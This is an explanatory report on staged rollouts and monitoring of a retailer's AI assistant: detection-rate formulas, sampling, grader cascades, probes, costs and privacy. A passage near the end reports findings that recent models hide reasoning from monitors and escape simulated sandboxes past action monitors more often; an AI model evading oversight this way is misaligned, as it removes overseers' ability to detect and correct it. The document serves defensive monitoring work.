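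Reviewers should check sessions from both versions without knowing which is which, especially at a first launch, where the grader may score a model's prose higher than an employee's. The grader must not change partway through, as MagicSchool's did when a supplier upgraded the model behind it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes safety filters whose versions cannot be changed after release, with a production version and a shadow version running side by side. A team could manage its graders the same way.

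Some failures appear only in long sessions, for instance when the assistant suggests in the thirtieth message something the customer ruled out in the second. Google's rule is that a canary must last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For a disputed return, that could be two weeks. In a canary's first hours, only the short and mostly easy sessions have finished, so its scores may look better than they will later. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) presents a way to estimate differences while outcomes are still arriving. These estimates accurately reflect what is known so far, but in many cases experimenters may have to wait until they have observed everyone for a set period.

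Early users may also differ from later ones. Zhao and colleagues warn about testing a feature in a couple of cities and then releasing it everywhere. If the retailer invites volunteers, it will get people who like chatbots. A random 1% of all customers is a fairer sample, but it may contain very few who write in Polish or use a screen reader, so the retailer checks groups separately at the 25% gate.

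Averages can hide such people even when they are in the sample. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix compare the whole spread of results, because two versions can have the same average delay before a film starts while one leaves more viewers with very long waits. Their test also ends once any remaining difference is too small to matter, so a healthy release doesn't stay in the canary indefinitely.

### Spreading a failure slowly

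Critics of staged rollouts object that if no gate measures the thing that goes wrong, the stages only slow the failure's spread. This happened to Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that carries web traffic for other companies. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a configuration change had to keep errors and response times within strict limits at each stage. On 29 October 2025 a faulty configuration passed every stage because the crash it caused came later, during a background cleanup. By then the change had gone worldwide, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" copy used for automatic rollback.

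The retailer's assistant could fail with a delay similar to Azure Front Door's, although Azure Front Door isn't an AI application. The assistant might refund the wrong customer, and the customer who was owed the money might not complain until their bank statement arrives. More stages would not help if every stage ended before the complaints began. Microsoft added stages and lengthened the pauses between them. It also made servers fully process each configuration before reporting success, so that this kind of delayed fault shows up within ten seconds. Engineers can now also restore any earlier working configuration. In another outage that month, the safeguards blocked a bad change until staff bypassed them during a manual cleanup, and Microsoft has since made that bypass impossible.

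Staging reduces early harm even from failures the gates don't measure, contrary to critics who say it achieves nothing in such cases. They are right that passing a gate is no evidence about those failures. If the retailer follows its plan but its monitors detect no serious failures, about 42 occur during the 16 days before full release, compared with 320 if it had launched to everyone. Customers and staff have those 16 days to notice what the monitors missed. If nobody does, failures then continue at 20 a day, the same rate as without staging.

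### Every update is a new rollout

A new model or a reworded instruction can change behaviour as much as the first launch did. In the experiments for *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, additions to a prompt improved some abilities and worsened others, including how well the model kept to a required format and followed instructions. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that every model update produce evidence that others can review, pass gates and remain reversible. Lonkar applies this even to repairs made during a canary, because once someone edits the assistant, the evidence gathered so far belongs to an earlier version.

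*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers hosting language models update them without announcing a new version, and recommends that customers run tests for each type of risk before accepting an update. Those tests caught regressions that did not show up in overall scores. A retailer can only refuse an update if its supplier lets it stay on a fixed version. Even an announced update may go wrong, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

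A team that edits its prompt every day can't test each edit for two weeks, and Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once. Lonkar suggests sorting changes by risk before testing them. The retailer might test a wording change for two days at 5% and save the full sequence for a new model or a higher refund limit.

Small declines can still add up over successive updates. If ten updates each raised the rate of poor answers by half a percentage point, each would pass a half-point margin, but together they would raise the rate from 2% to 7%. Lonkar therefore compares new versions with a fixed reference version on the qualities that must not decline, and requires a separate test before anyone replaces that reference.

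## How quickly does partial monitoring find a rare failure?

Comparing the assistant with the human agents works for faults that occur in a few sessions per hundred. The retailer's serious failures occur in one session in 10,000, or about one a day at 5% exposure. The team will usually learn of such a failure when a monitor flags a single case, long before there are enough cases to compare rates. The team can estimate beforehand how long the first flag is likely to take and how many customers the failure will reach by then.

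### Failures before the first detection

The calculation uses five numbers: N, the sessions a day at full exposure; e, the exposure; s, the coverage; r, the monitor's recall; and p, the share of sessions that end in a serious failure. The new system serves N × e sessions a day, of which N × e × p fail. The monitor examines a share s of these failures and flags a share r of the ones it examines:

detections per day = N × e × s × r × p

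The average wait from launch to the first detection is 1 divided by this figure. Multiplying the wait by the number of failures a day gives the number of failures up to and including the first one detected, and N, e and p cancel out:

failures up to the first detection = 1 ÷ (s × r)

Each failure has a chance of s × r of coming to the team's attention, so it takes 1/(s × r) failures on average for the team to notice one, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Exposure and the failure rate affect how quickly failures occur, but not how many occur before the team notices one. A failure half as common takes twice as long to find, but on average it reaches just as many customers first.

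The team then needs time to respond. If it takes L days, the failure reaches another N × e × p × L customers, and here exposure matters while coverage doesn't:

total failures = 1 ÷ (s × r) + N × e × p × L

For the retailer, N is 200,000 and p is 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 0.8, the averages are:

| | Wait for the first detection | Failures up to the first detection | Total with a one-day response |
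|---|---|---|---|
| 5% exposure, 1% coverage | 125 days | 125 | 126 |
| 5% exposure, 100% coverage | 1.25 days | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 100% exposure, 5% coverage | 1.25 days | 25 | 45 |
| 100% exposure, 100% coverage | 1.5 hours | 1.25 | 21.25 |

In both the second and third rows, monitors examine 10,000 sessions a day, and the wait is the same. But the third row has 20 times as many failures before discovery, because 19 out of every 20 failures happen in sessions that no monitor examines.

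If a team following the first row admits 5% of its customers and holds that stage for two weeks, there is an 89% chance that its monitor will flag none of the 14 or so failures. The assistant would then pass the gate, and the team might think it had been careful because it had admitted so few customers. With full coverage, the chance of finding nothing in two weeks is about one in 70,000.

These are averages, and results in the first row vary widely. Half of teams in that position would have detected one by the 87th failure, but one in 20 would still have found nothing after 370. With full coverage, a team catches the first failure 80% of the time and misses both of the first two 4% of the time. The detection delay, measured from the first failure rather than from launch, averages 124 days in the first row and six hours in the second.

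The team's response time affects whether lower exposure or higher coverage helps more. With a one-day response, a 5% release with only 6% coverage harms about as many customers as a fully monitored launch to everyone. If the on-call engineer can switch the assistant off within an hour of a detection, the fully monitored launch to everyone results in about two failures in total, while the 5% release with 1% coverage still has 125. If the alarm goes off on Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday, the fully monitored launch to everyone results in about 61 failures, compared with about four for a fully monitored 5% release.

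The formula also helps a team with a fixed monitoring budget choose its exposure. Suppose the retailer can examine 10,000 sessions a day. Between full exposure and 5%, the average wait for the first detection stays at 1.25 days, so the harm before detection falls in proportion to exposure. At 5%, the retailer examines every session, and a smaller release lengthens the wait without reducing that harm. At 1% exposure, an average of 1.25 failures still occur up to the first detection, which takes more than six days. The smaller release does still limit the harm during the response. A retailer that can respond within a day would therefore do well to hold its longest early stage at about 5%, the largest release it can examine completely.

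### What two silent weeks prove

Suppose the retailer runs the 5% stage for two weeks with full coverage, and the monitor flags no serious failures in 140,000 sessions. The assistant may still have some. If M is the number of examined sessions, the chance of no detections is about exp(−M × r × p). This drops to 5% when M × r × p reaches 3, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is no higher than

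p = 3 ÷ (M × r) = 3 ÷ (140,000 × 0.8) ≈ 1 in 37,000

If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 out of 100 such fortnights would produce a detection. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 1% coverage, the same two weeks yield only 1,400 examined sessions and a limit of about 1 in 370. The retailer could have 27 serious failures a day at 5% exposure and still detect none. At that coverage, it would need 1,400 days to examine as many sessions as full coverage does in two weeks.

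Even the better result does not rule out harm, since a rate of 1 in 37,000 would mean about five failures a day at full exposure. To show that failures would occur less than once a day at full exposure, the retailer would have to examine about 750,000 sessions without detecting one. That takes 75 days at 5% exposure but less than four at full exposure, provided coverage stays at 100%. A team is unlikely to stay at 5% for 75 days, so some of the evidence will have to come after full release.

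A report of "no incidents this month" therefore means little without the number of sessions examined. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that AI incident records in general need to include how much the system was used, because a failure rate can't be calculated without it. They found that self-driving companies ranked differently on failures per mile than on total failures.

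### When coverage may fall

A long silence allows a team to examine fewer sessions, and the rule of three gives a limit on what it gives up. If the monitor has flagged nothing in M sessions and the team stops examining D sessions a day, it will miss at most

3 × D ÷ M detections a day

with 95% confidence. Recall cancels out, because the monitor would have missed the same share of failures anyway.

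Suppose the retailer has reached full exposure and wants to cut coverage from 100% to 5%, leaving 190,000 sessions a day unmonitored. If it did this after 140,000 monitored sessions without a detection, it could lose as many as four detections a day. After 4 million such sessions, or 20 days at full exposure and full coverage, the limit is one a week. The retailer might accept that for a wrong delivery date but not for a leaked address, so it should set coverage separately for each kind of failure.

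A retailer that can examine only 10,000 sessions a day can use the same rule at each gate. Going from 5% to 25% exposure adds 40,000 sessions a day that nobody will examine. After two weeks without detecting a failure, the retailer could be missing almost one failure a day that it would have detected with a larger monitoring budget.

A good record doesn't help the team find a new failure sooner, because the number of failures up to the first detection is still 1 ÷ (s × r). The team should also set a minimum coverage, based on how many cases of each failure it could tolerate before learning of it. If it could tolerate 25, then 5% coverage is enough with a recall of 0.8. If it could tolerate only two, it needs about 63%. If it couldn't tolerate even one, it needs a blocking monitor or an employee's approval, because after-the-fact monitoring detects a failure only after it has reached a customer.

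Coverage should go back up after an update, because the silent sessions belong to the earlier version. Pan, Hong and Xie note that changes to a system's tools or to the documents it draws on also make its evidence outdated. For the retailer, a new model resets M to zero. At full exposure and 5% coverage, examining another 140,000 sessions would take two weeks, and if the update introduced a new kind of failure, an average of 25 would occur before the first detection. At full coverage, the figures would be 17 hours and 1.25 failures. Both plans require 140,000 examinations, so the higher coverage costs no more in total if the team lowers it again afterwards. If the retailer can't examine that many sessions in a day, it can release the update to 5% of customers and spend most of its monitoring budget on their sessions.

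An update can also make a monitor unreliable. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that learn what healthy runs look like from measurements such as response times, tool calls and the wording of each step. A monitor fitted to one model did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones when applied to an agent running on another model, and it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After refitting on the new model, it separated them well. A grader that works from written criteria probably depends less on the model being monitored, but the retailer should still plant some failures after an update and check that its monitors catch them, because an absence of alarms could otherwise mean either a healthy assistant or a broken monitor.

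### Failures that come in clusters

All of this assumes that failures occur independently. Pan, Hong and Xie examined 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. If such events are independent and their rate changes smoothly, the variance of the monthly counts should be about equal to their average. This was roughly true for Cruise and Zoox, but the variance was twice as large as expected for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Changes in routes or fleets may explain some of the extra variance.

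Finding no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when failures come in clusters. If the retailer's failures came in groups of three, and the monitor always caught or missed a whole group, two weeks without a detected failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 37,000.

A large cluster of failures is easier to find, even with a small sample. Suppose a fault in the customer database makes the assistant give out 300 wrong addresses in an hour. With 1% coverage, the team has a 91% chance of detecting at least one, but when it does, the first detection comes on average after about 95 customers have received a wrong address. With full coverage, the team would usually detect the fault after the first or second wrong address, and a quick rollback could spare most of the remaining customers.

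### Misuse that starts after wide release

The failure rate may also change as more people get access. Fraudsters have little reason to study an assistant that only 5% of customers can use. Once everyone has it, someone may find a wording that gets them an undeserved refund. Two weeks without a detected failure at 5% exposure would be no evidence against that risk.

Suppose such fraud begins after full release and affects one session in 10,000. A retailer that has already cut its coverage to 5% would have 25 failures before it learns of the fraud and 20 more during a one-day response (third row of the table). With full coverage it would have about 21 in total. Delay does more harm if the trick spreads. If the daily number of fraudulent refunds starts at one and doubles every day, there are 31 in the first five days and another 32 on the sixth.

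A team should therefore restart its count of sessions without an observed failure after each large increase in exposure, and reduce coverage only after a long run of such sessions at the new level. A retailer with a fixed monitoring budget can't wait, because its coverage falls just as new kinds of users arrive. It therefore has less protection against late misuse than one would infer from its early record.

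### Forecasting failures from near misses

A team can learn more from a stage with no observed failures by measuring how close the system came to failing, since a message that got a safe reply might get a harmful one if sent again. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a message's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

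Suppose the retailer estimates this probability for 1,000 customer messages. The worst one in 100 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the assistant reveal someone else's address, and the worst one in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrank by a quarter when the number of messages grew tenfold. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a quarter. For the worst message in 10,000, the exponent is −2.25, a chance of about 0.6%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is −1.69, or about 2%. In practice Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores, using

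log S = aψ + b, with ψ = −log(−log q)

where q is a message's elicitation probability, S is the share of messages that score higher than ψ, and a and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is especially dangerous, because many small chances add up.

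Going from 5% exposure to 100% is a twentyfold increase, well within the hundredfold range of that test. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. But a tenfold error is large when a team needs to know whether to expect one failure a week or one a day. The forecast also assumes that future messages will resemble past ones, and the researchers did not test it against people who adapt their requests to the model. It may miss fraudsters who arrive after full release.

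Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the method can fail badly even without such people. If one kind of message is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the highest test scores don't reflect it. They used the method to forecast the risk that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

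Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third. But a retailer that rents its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it this way, and the training needs many scored examples of the kinds of message missing from the test set.

Very small elicitation probabilities are also hard to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer samples because it draws replies from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for how much less likely the real model is to give them. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability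 of around 1 in 10,000 for a given message, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful one 95% of the time. This helps a team that already suspects a message is dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how often customers will send that message.

### Recall is the weakest number

The retailer knows its exposure and coverage exactly, but the recall of 0.8 is an assumption, and such assumptions can be far off. To calculate when a cheap monitor should pass a case to a language model judge, Dubey assumed that the judge would catch 90% of failures. When Dubey tested the judge on 161 labelled prompts, it caught 55%. It caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had worked from corrupted material.

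With a recall of 0.55, the retailer at full coverage would have on average 1.8 failures up to and including the first one it detects, instead of 1.25. For a type of failure with a recall of 0.18, it would have 5.6, and after two weeks without a detection it could conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 8,400. A single average can hide a low recall for one type of failure, so a team should measure recall separately for each serious type it can think of.

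Recall is likely to be lowest for unanticipated kinds of failure. Dubey planted most of the failures in the experiments. Among failures that arose naturally, the monitors fitted to healthy runs caught one of three fabrications and did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. A simple check that the agent had finished its task caught all seven cases in which it had silently given up. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with Wu's test, in which the monitor missed every failure of a new kind.

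When recall is zero, more coverage doesn't help. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) illustrates this with a composite of several business deployments. A system began to write longer and longer replies, which took up storage and kept users waiting. The team had no alert for length and found the problem three weeks later while going through old support tickets.

Customers act as a second monitor that covers every session. If a share c of failures leads to a complaint that staff recognise, the number of failures before discovery falls to about 1 ÷ (s × r + c). If c is 2%, the retailer would discover the problem after about 36 failures instead of 125 at 5% exposure and 1% coverage. If its monitors can't recognise the failure, discovery would take about 50 failures at any coverage, or 50 days at 5% exposure and two and a half days at full exposure. Complaints also arrive late, so the true wait would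 be longer.

Staff who read random sessions can notice problems that no monitor looks for, but they read very few sessions. At 50 sessions a day, which is 0.5% of the traffic at 5% exposure, they would find a flaw that affects one session in 100 after about two days, but a failure that affects one in 10,000 only after about 200 days. Reading is therefore a good way to find common unexpected problems, but not rare ones. Supporters of growing monitoring are right that more coverage by the planned monitors won't help with those rare problems either. The team needs complaints to reach the right people, and it needs to keep exposure low until it knows more.

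Recall may also fall as models improve. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a report on how oversight of AI systems could degrade, based on 25 expert interviews. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presents the report, and AISI has since tracked whether this is happening in its tests of new models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the results for a wider audience.

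According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at keeping particular things out of their written reasoning when told to. In tests where researchers asked models to escape from weakly protected simulated environments, recent models also got past a monitor of their actions more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

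These tests matter most for agents with wide access to computer systems. The retailer's assistant mostly fails by making mistakes, and a monitor can check a refund against the order database without reading the model's reasoning. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, so even the retailer shouldn't assume that recall measured on one model will hold for the next.

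If recall halves, the number of failures up to the first detection doubles at any level of coverage. A team that examines half its sessions can compensate by examining all of them, but a team already at full coverage needs another monitor that catches what the first one misses. In Dubey's experiment, for example, the cheap monitor caught all the cases of corrupted material in the data used for the comparison, while the judge missed most of them.

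## What does full monitoring cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Monitoring everything takes computing power and staff time to deal with false alarms. It also makes customers wait, wrongly blocks some users, reduces privacy and delays the launch. A second monitor that catches what the first one misses costs more money to run, raises more false alarms and may keep customers waiting longer. A small rollout reduces only the drawbacks that grow with traffic.

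The table shows the retailer's costs for one grader that reads 3,000 tokens per session (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The assumptions are a price of $1 per million tokens, a 1% false alarm rate and three minutes of staff time per flag.

| Cost | At 1% exposure | At full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 million tokens a day, $6 | 600 million tokens a day, $600 |
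| Human review of false alarms | 20 a day, 1 hour | 2,000 a day, 100 hours |
| Wrongly blocked sessions, if the grader can block | 20 a day | 2,000 a day |
| Stored conversations after 90 days | 180,000 | 18 million |
| Waiting time per customer | The same | The same |
| Building and tuning the grader | The same | The same |
| Delay to the launch | The same | The same |

Human review is the largest running cost. A hundred hours of review a day would take 12 or 13 people and, at $30 an hour, cost $3,000, five times as much as the computing. Rao and colleagues list human review during a rapid rollout as a barrier to monitoring, because the number of sessions can grow faster than a team can hire.

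### A second opinion on each flag

The retailer can have a more careful model re-examine each flag before staff see it. If that model lets through only 5% of the false alarms, staff get about 100 a day and need five hours to review them. Even at $10 per million tokens, the careful model adds about $60 a day, because it reads just the flagged sessions. The 5% is an assumption, but it is plausible because MagicSchool's second model failed to confirm 94% of the flags it re-examined.

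The retailer loses some recall in exchange. If each model has a recall of 0.9 and they make their mistakes independently, the two together catch 81% of the failures (0.9 × 0.9). Of the 20 serious failures a day at full exposure, about 16 would reach staff instead of 18. But about one in seven of the flags staff opened would be a real failure, compared with one in 112 without the second model.

Two models built in similar ways probably don't make independent mistakes. If they miss the same failures, their combined recall could be as high as 0.9, but they may also raise many of the same false alarms, so the second model would remove fewer of them. The retailer can't work this out from separate tests of each model. It should plant known failures at the start of the process and count how many reach a person.

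### Cheaper checks on every session

A team can also save on computing by using a cheap model to check everything and an expensive one to check only what looks suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports measurements from the first generation of classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

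*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors, including a single classifier that reads each reply together with the question, and a cascade in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. Because the small classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, Anthropic could make it oversensitive without annoying users.

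The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. Compared with running the large one on everything, the cascade therefore costs

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. To save much more, Anthropic needed a cheaper first check.

Its third successor uses a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

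p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. They smooth the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

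The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic combines their scores for exchanges that reach the classifier instead of requiring both to raise an alarm.

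| System | Computing, compared with the older design | Share of live queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

If the older design adds about 24% to the computing cost of running a model, the newest adds roughly 1%. Part of the saving came from ordinary engineering, since a newer classifier and a faster pipeline cut costs threefold before the cascade reduced them further.

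The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, measured in shadow mode over December 2025, with the 0.38% from the year before. But the earlier figure is a percentage of conversations, while the later one is a percentage of queries, and when they measured the older design themselves, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more than the two before it.

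The evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat than the cascade is also limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. If the system were only as strong as the cascade, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding one or none.

The retailer can make few of these savings directly. A probe needs the model's activations, which a company that rents its model usually can't see. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that implements one fixed policy for one model, and says that extending such probes to other harms will require new training data, clear policies and separate evaluations. Suppliers can do that work. Google, for example, has added probes to live versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The retailer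 may benefit from a supplier's probes against misuse, but suppliers won't train one on the retailer's refund policy.

Anthropic's refusal rates don't apply to the retailer either. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, whereas the retailer's assistant regularly handles borderline refunds, so a refund grader will probably raise more false alarms. As a cheap first check, the retailer can use a short conventional program to detect whether the assistant issued a refund, or whether a reply contains an address that isn't on the customer's account.

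### Several layers of investigation

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a longer chain of steps for monitoring AI agents inside the company. It begins with activation probes, which inspect every token a model produces, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring*. The next steps are a model that reviews suspicious activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI wants people to be able to intervene before an incident escalates. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that a system OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed its coding agents' sessions only after they had ended.

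The retailer could build a simpler version. Suppose coded rules and a small classifier flag 5% of sessions, or 10,000 a day. A grader reads those for $30 and passes on 500. An agent then checks each of the 500 against the order database, using 50,000 tokens per session, and sends 50 to staff. The agent costs $25 a day, compared with $10,000 if it checked every session.

But each layer can discard a real failure. If all three layers have a recall of 0.9 and miss failures independently, 73% of failures reach a person, or about 15 of the 20 a day. The first layer's mistakes matter most, because no later layer examines the sessions it discards. A team therefore has to check some sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

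Restricting what an application can do also leaves less to monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places monitoring alongside blocking safeguards and sandboxing (confining a model to a closed-off computing environment). If the retailer's assistant can look up only the current customer's account, it has far fewer ways to leak someone else's address.

### Waiting and wrongful blocks

A blocking monitor can avoid most of the delay by checking the response as the model generates it. Anthropic's classifiers do this, checking each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation so far.

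If a monitor rereads a conversation from the start after every exchange, the cost mounts quickly. Ten exchanges of 300 tokens make a session of 3,000 tokens, but the monitor would read

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 tokens

or five and a half times as many. At full exposure that is 3.3 billion tokens a day. Prompt caching, which saves the work a model has already done on earlier text, removes much of this cost, and Cunningham and colleagues say it makes continuous checking practical.

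False alarms are a bigger problem for customers than the wait. With a 1% false alarm rate, someone who uses the assistant ten times a year has about a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that year. With a 0.05% rate, the chance is about 0.5%. A small rollout exposes fewer customers to this risk but doesn't reduce it for those included.

When a monitor raises a false alarm, pausing the agent does less damage than refusing the task, because the user can let the work continue. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for hours or days without supervision. When it finds signs that the agent is evading a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

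OpenAI could leave that decision to its users because they were its own employees. The retailer can't ask a customer to decide whether their own refund is suspicious, so an employee has to decide while the customer waits. The retailer can reduce the number of pauses by letting the monitor pause only refunds. If one session in 20 includes a refund, a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt 100 legitimate refunds a day, which staff could review in five hours.

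### Choosing which sessions to examine

With a budget of 10,000 examined sessions a day, the retailer has to choose 5% of its sessions at full exposure.

The simplest method is to choose the sample at random. The sample then represents all the traffic, so the team can estimate how often any failure occurs, including kinds it didn't expect. But on average the sample would contain only one of the day's 20 serious failures.

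Sampling by risk finds more problems. Cribl's *Sample or Throttle High-Volume LLM Telemetry*, a guide from a company that sells telemetry software, suggests keeping every record that shows an error, a triggered guardrail or an unusually long request, and sampling the routine ones. These rules would help the retailer little, because a refund to the wrong person can happen in a short session with no error or alarm. It would be better to choose records by what the assistant did, such as issuing a refund.

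Suppose one session in ten involves a refund or an account lookup, and those sessions contain 16 of the 20 serious failures. If the retailer examines 9,000 of these 20,000 sessions and 1,000 of the other 180,000, it will see about seven serious failures a day, compared with one under random sampling. However, it will see a serious failure from the other sessions only about once every 45 days, instead of once every five.

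The team also has to correct its estimates for the different sampling rates. Each failure it finds in a risky session stands for 20,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 2.2 failures, and each one in an ordinary session stands for 180. Because one failure found in an ordinary session would raise that day's estimate by 180, the team should combine several weeks of results before relying on the total.

Customers' reactions offer another way to choose which conversations to review. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having reasoning models read real interactions for subtle signs that the user wasn't helped, then diagnose what the model did wrong. The aim is to find failures that nobody listed in advance, including some that users haven't noticed. The retailer's customers might show such signs by repeating a question or suddenly asking for a human. But someone who receives an undeserved refund has no reason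 to complain. A customer whose address the assistant gives to a stranger isn't part of the conversation, so the retailer would still need a random sample and its specific checks.

### Recording everything and analysing part of it

A retailer that analyses only a sample can still record every session, because text takes up little space. At about four characters per token, 600 million tokens a day come to 2.4 gigabytes, or less than a terabyte a year, though detailed records of each tool call could multiply that several times. Discarding routine sessions would therefore save the retailer little, and it couldn't search them later.

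Searching stored sessions costs more than storing them. If the retailer discovers an invented refund policy after 20 days at full exposure, it must search 4 million sessions. Having a grader read them all would take 12 billion tokens and cost $12,000. If an ordinary text search first narrows them to the tenth that mention refunds, the cost falls to $1,200. Unlike a grader that runs from the first day, this search costs money only if the failure turns up, but the failure reaches customers throughout those 20 days.

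Records of long agent sessions can cost far more to analyse. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read these records. It also had to ask OpenAI more than once to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A team that expects to search its records in an emergency should arrange that capacity beforehand.

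Logs can also be hard to assemble. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle with records scattered across different systems. The retailer's conversations might be stored with its model supplier, its refunds with a payment company and its addresses in its own database. If these records don't share a session number, nobody can reconstruct what happened, however much each system stores.

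The greater objection to recording everything is privacy. Customers tell the assistant where they live, what they bought and sometimes why they are returning it. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. They warn that removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. They also note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent a company from sharing its records with outside investigators.

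Analyzing sessions immediately can be better for privacy than archiving them. If a grader scores each session on the day it takes place, the retailer could delete the harmless ones within a week. But it could then no longer search them for failures it hadn't thought of, which is the main reason to keep records.

A time limit is a reasonable compromise. The retailer could keep full conversations for 60 days, since some customers won't complain until they see a monthly bank statement, and let only a few employees open them. After that it could keep only a record of the tools the assistant used, the amounts it paid and the graders' scores. It could also replace each address with the same code every time it appears, so that staff could still find replies containing another customer's address without reading the address. A small rollout limits the exposure further, since at 1% the retailer would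 hold 120,000 conversations after 60 days instead of 12 million.

### Costs that a small launch doesn't reduce

The retailer has to build and test a grader before relying on it, whether there are 2,000 sessions a day or 200,000. Rao and colleagues report a shortage of reliable examples to test monitors against, because correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. They also found that organisations struggle to hire people who know what to monitor, and one workshop participant warned that the lack of experts could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

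The retailer's own figures show why the examples are scarce. To measure a recall of about 0.8 to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 labelled failures

If one session in 10,000 ends in a serious failure, staff would have to read about 620,000 sessions to find 62 failures. At three minutes per session, that is 31,000 hours of work. At 1% exposure, 62 failures would also take 310 days to occur. The retailer therefore has to write the test failures itself, which it can do before it has any customers.

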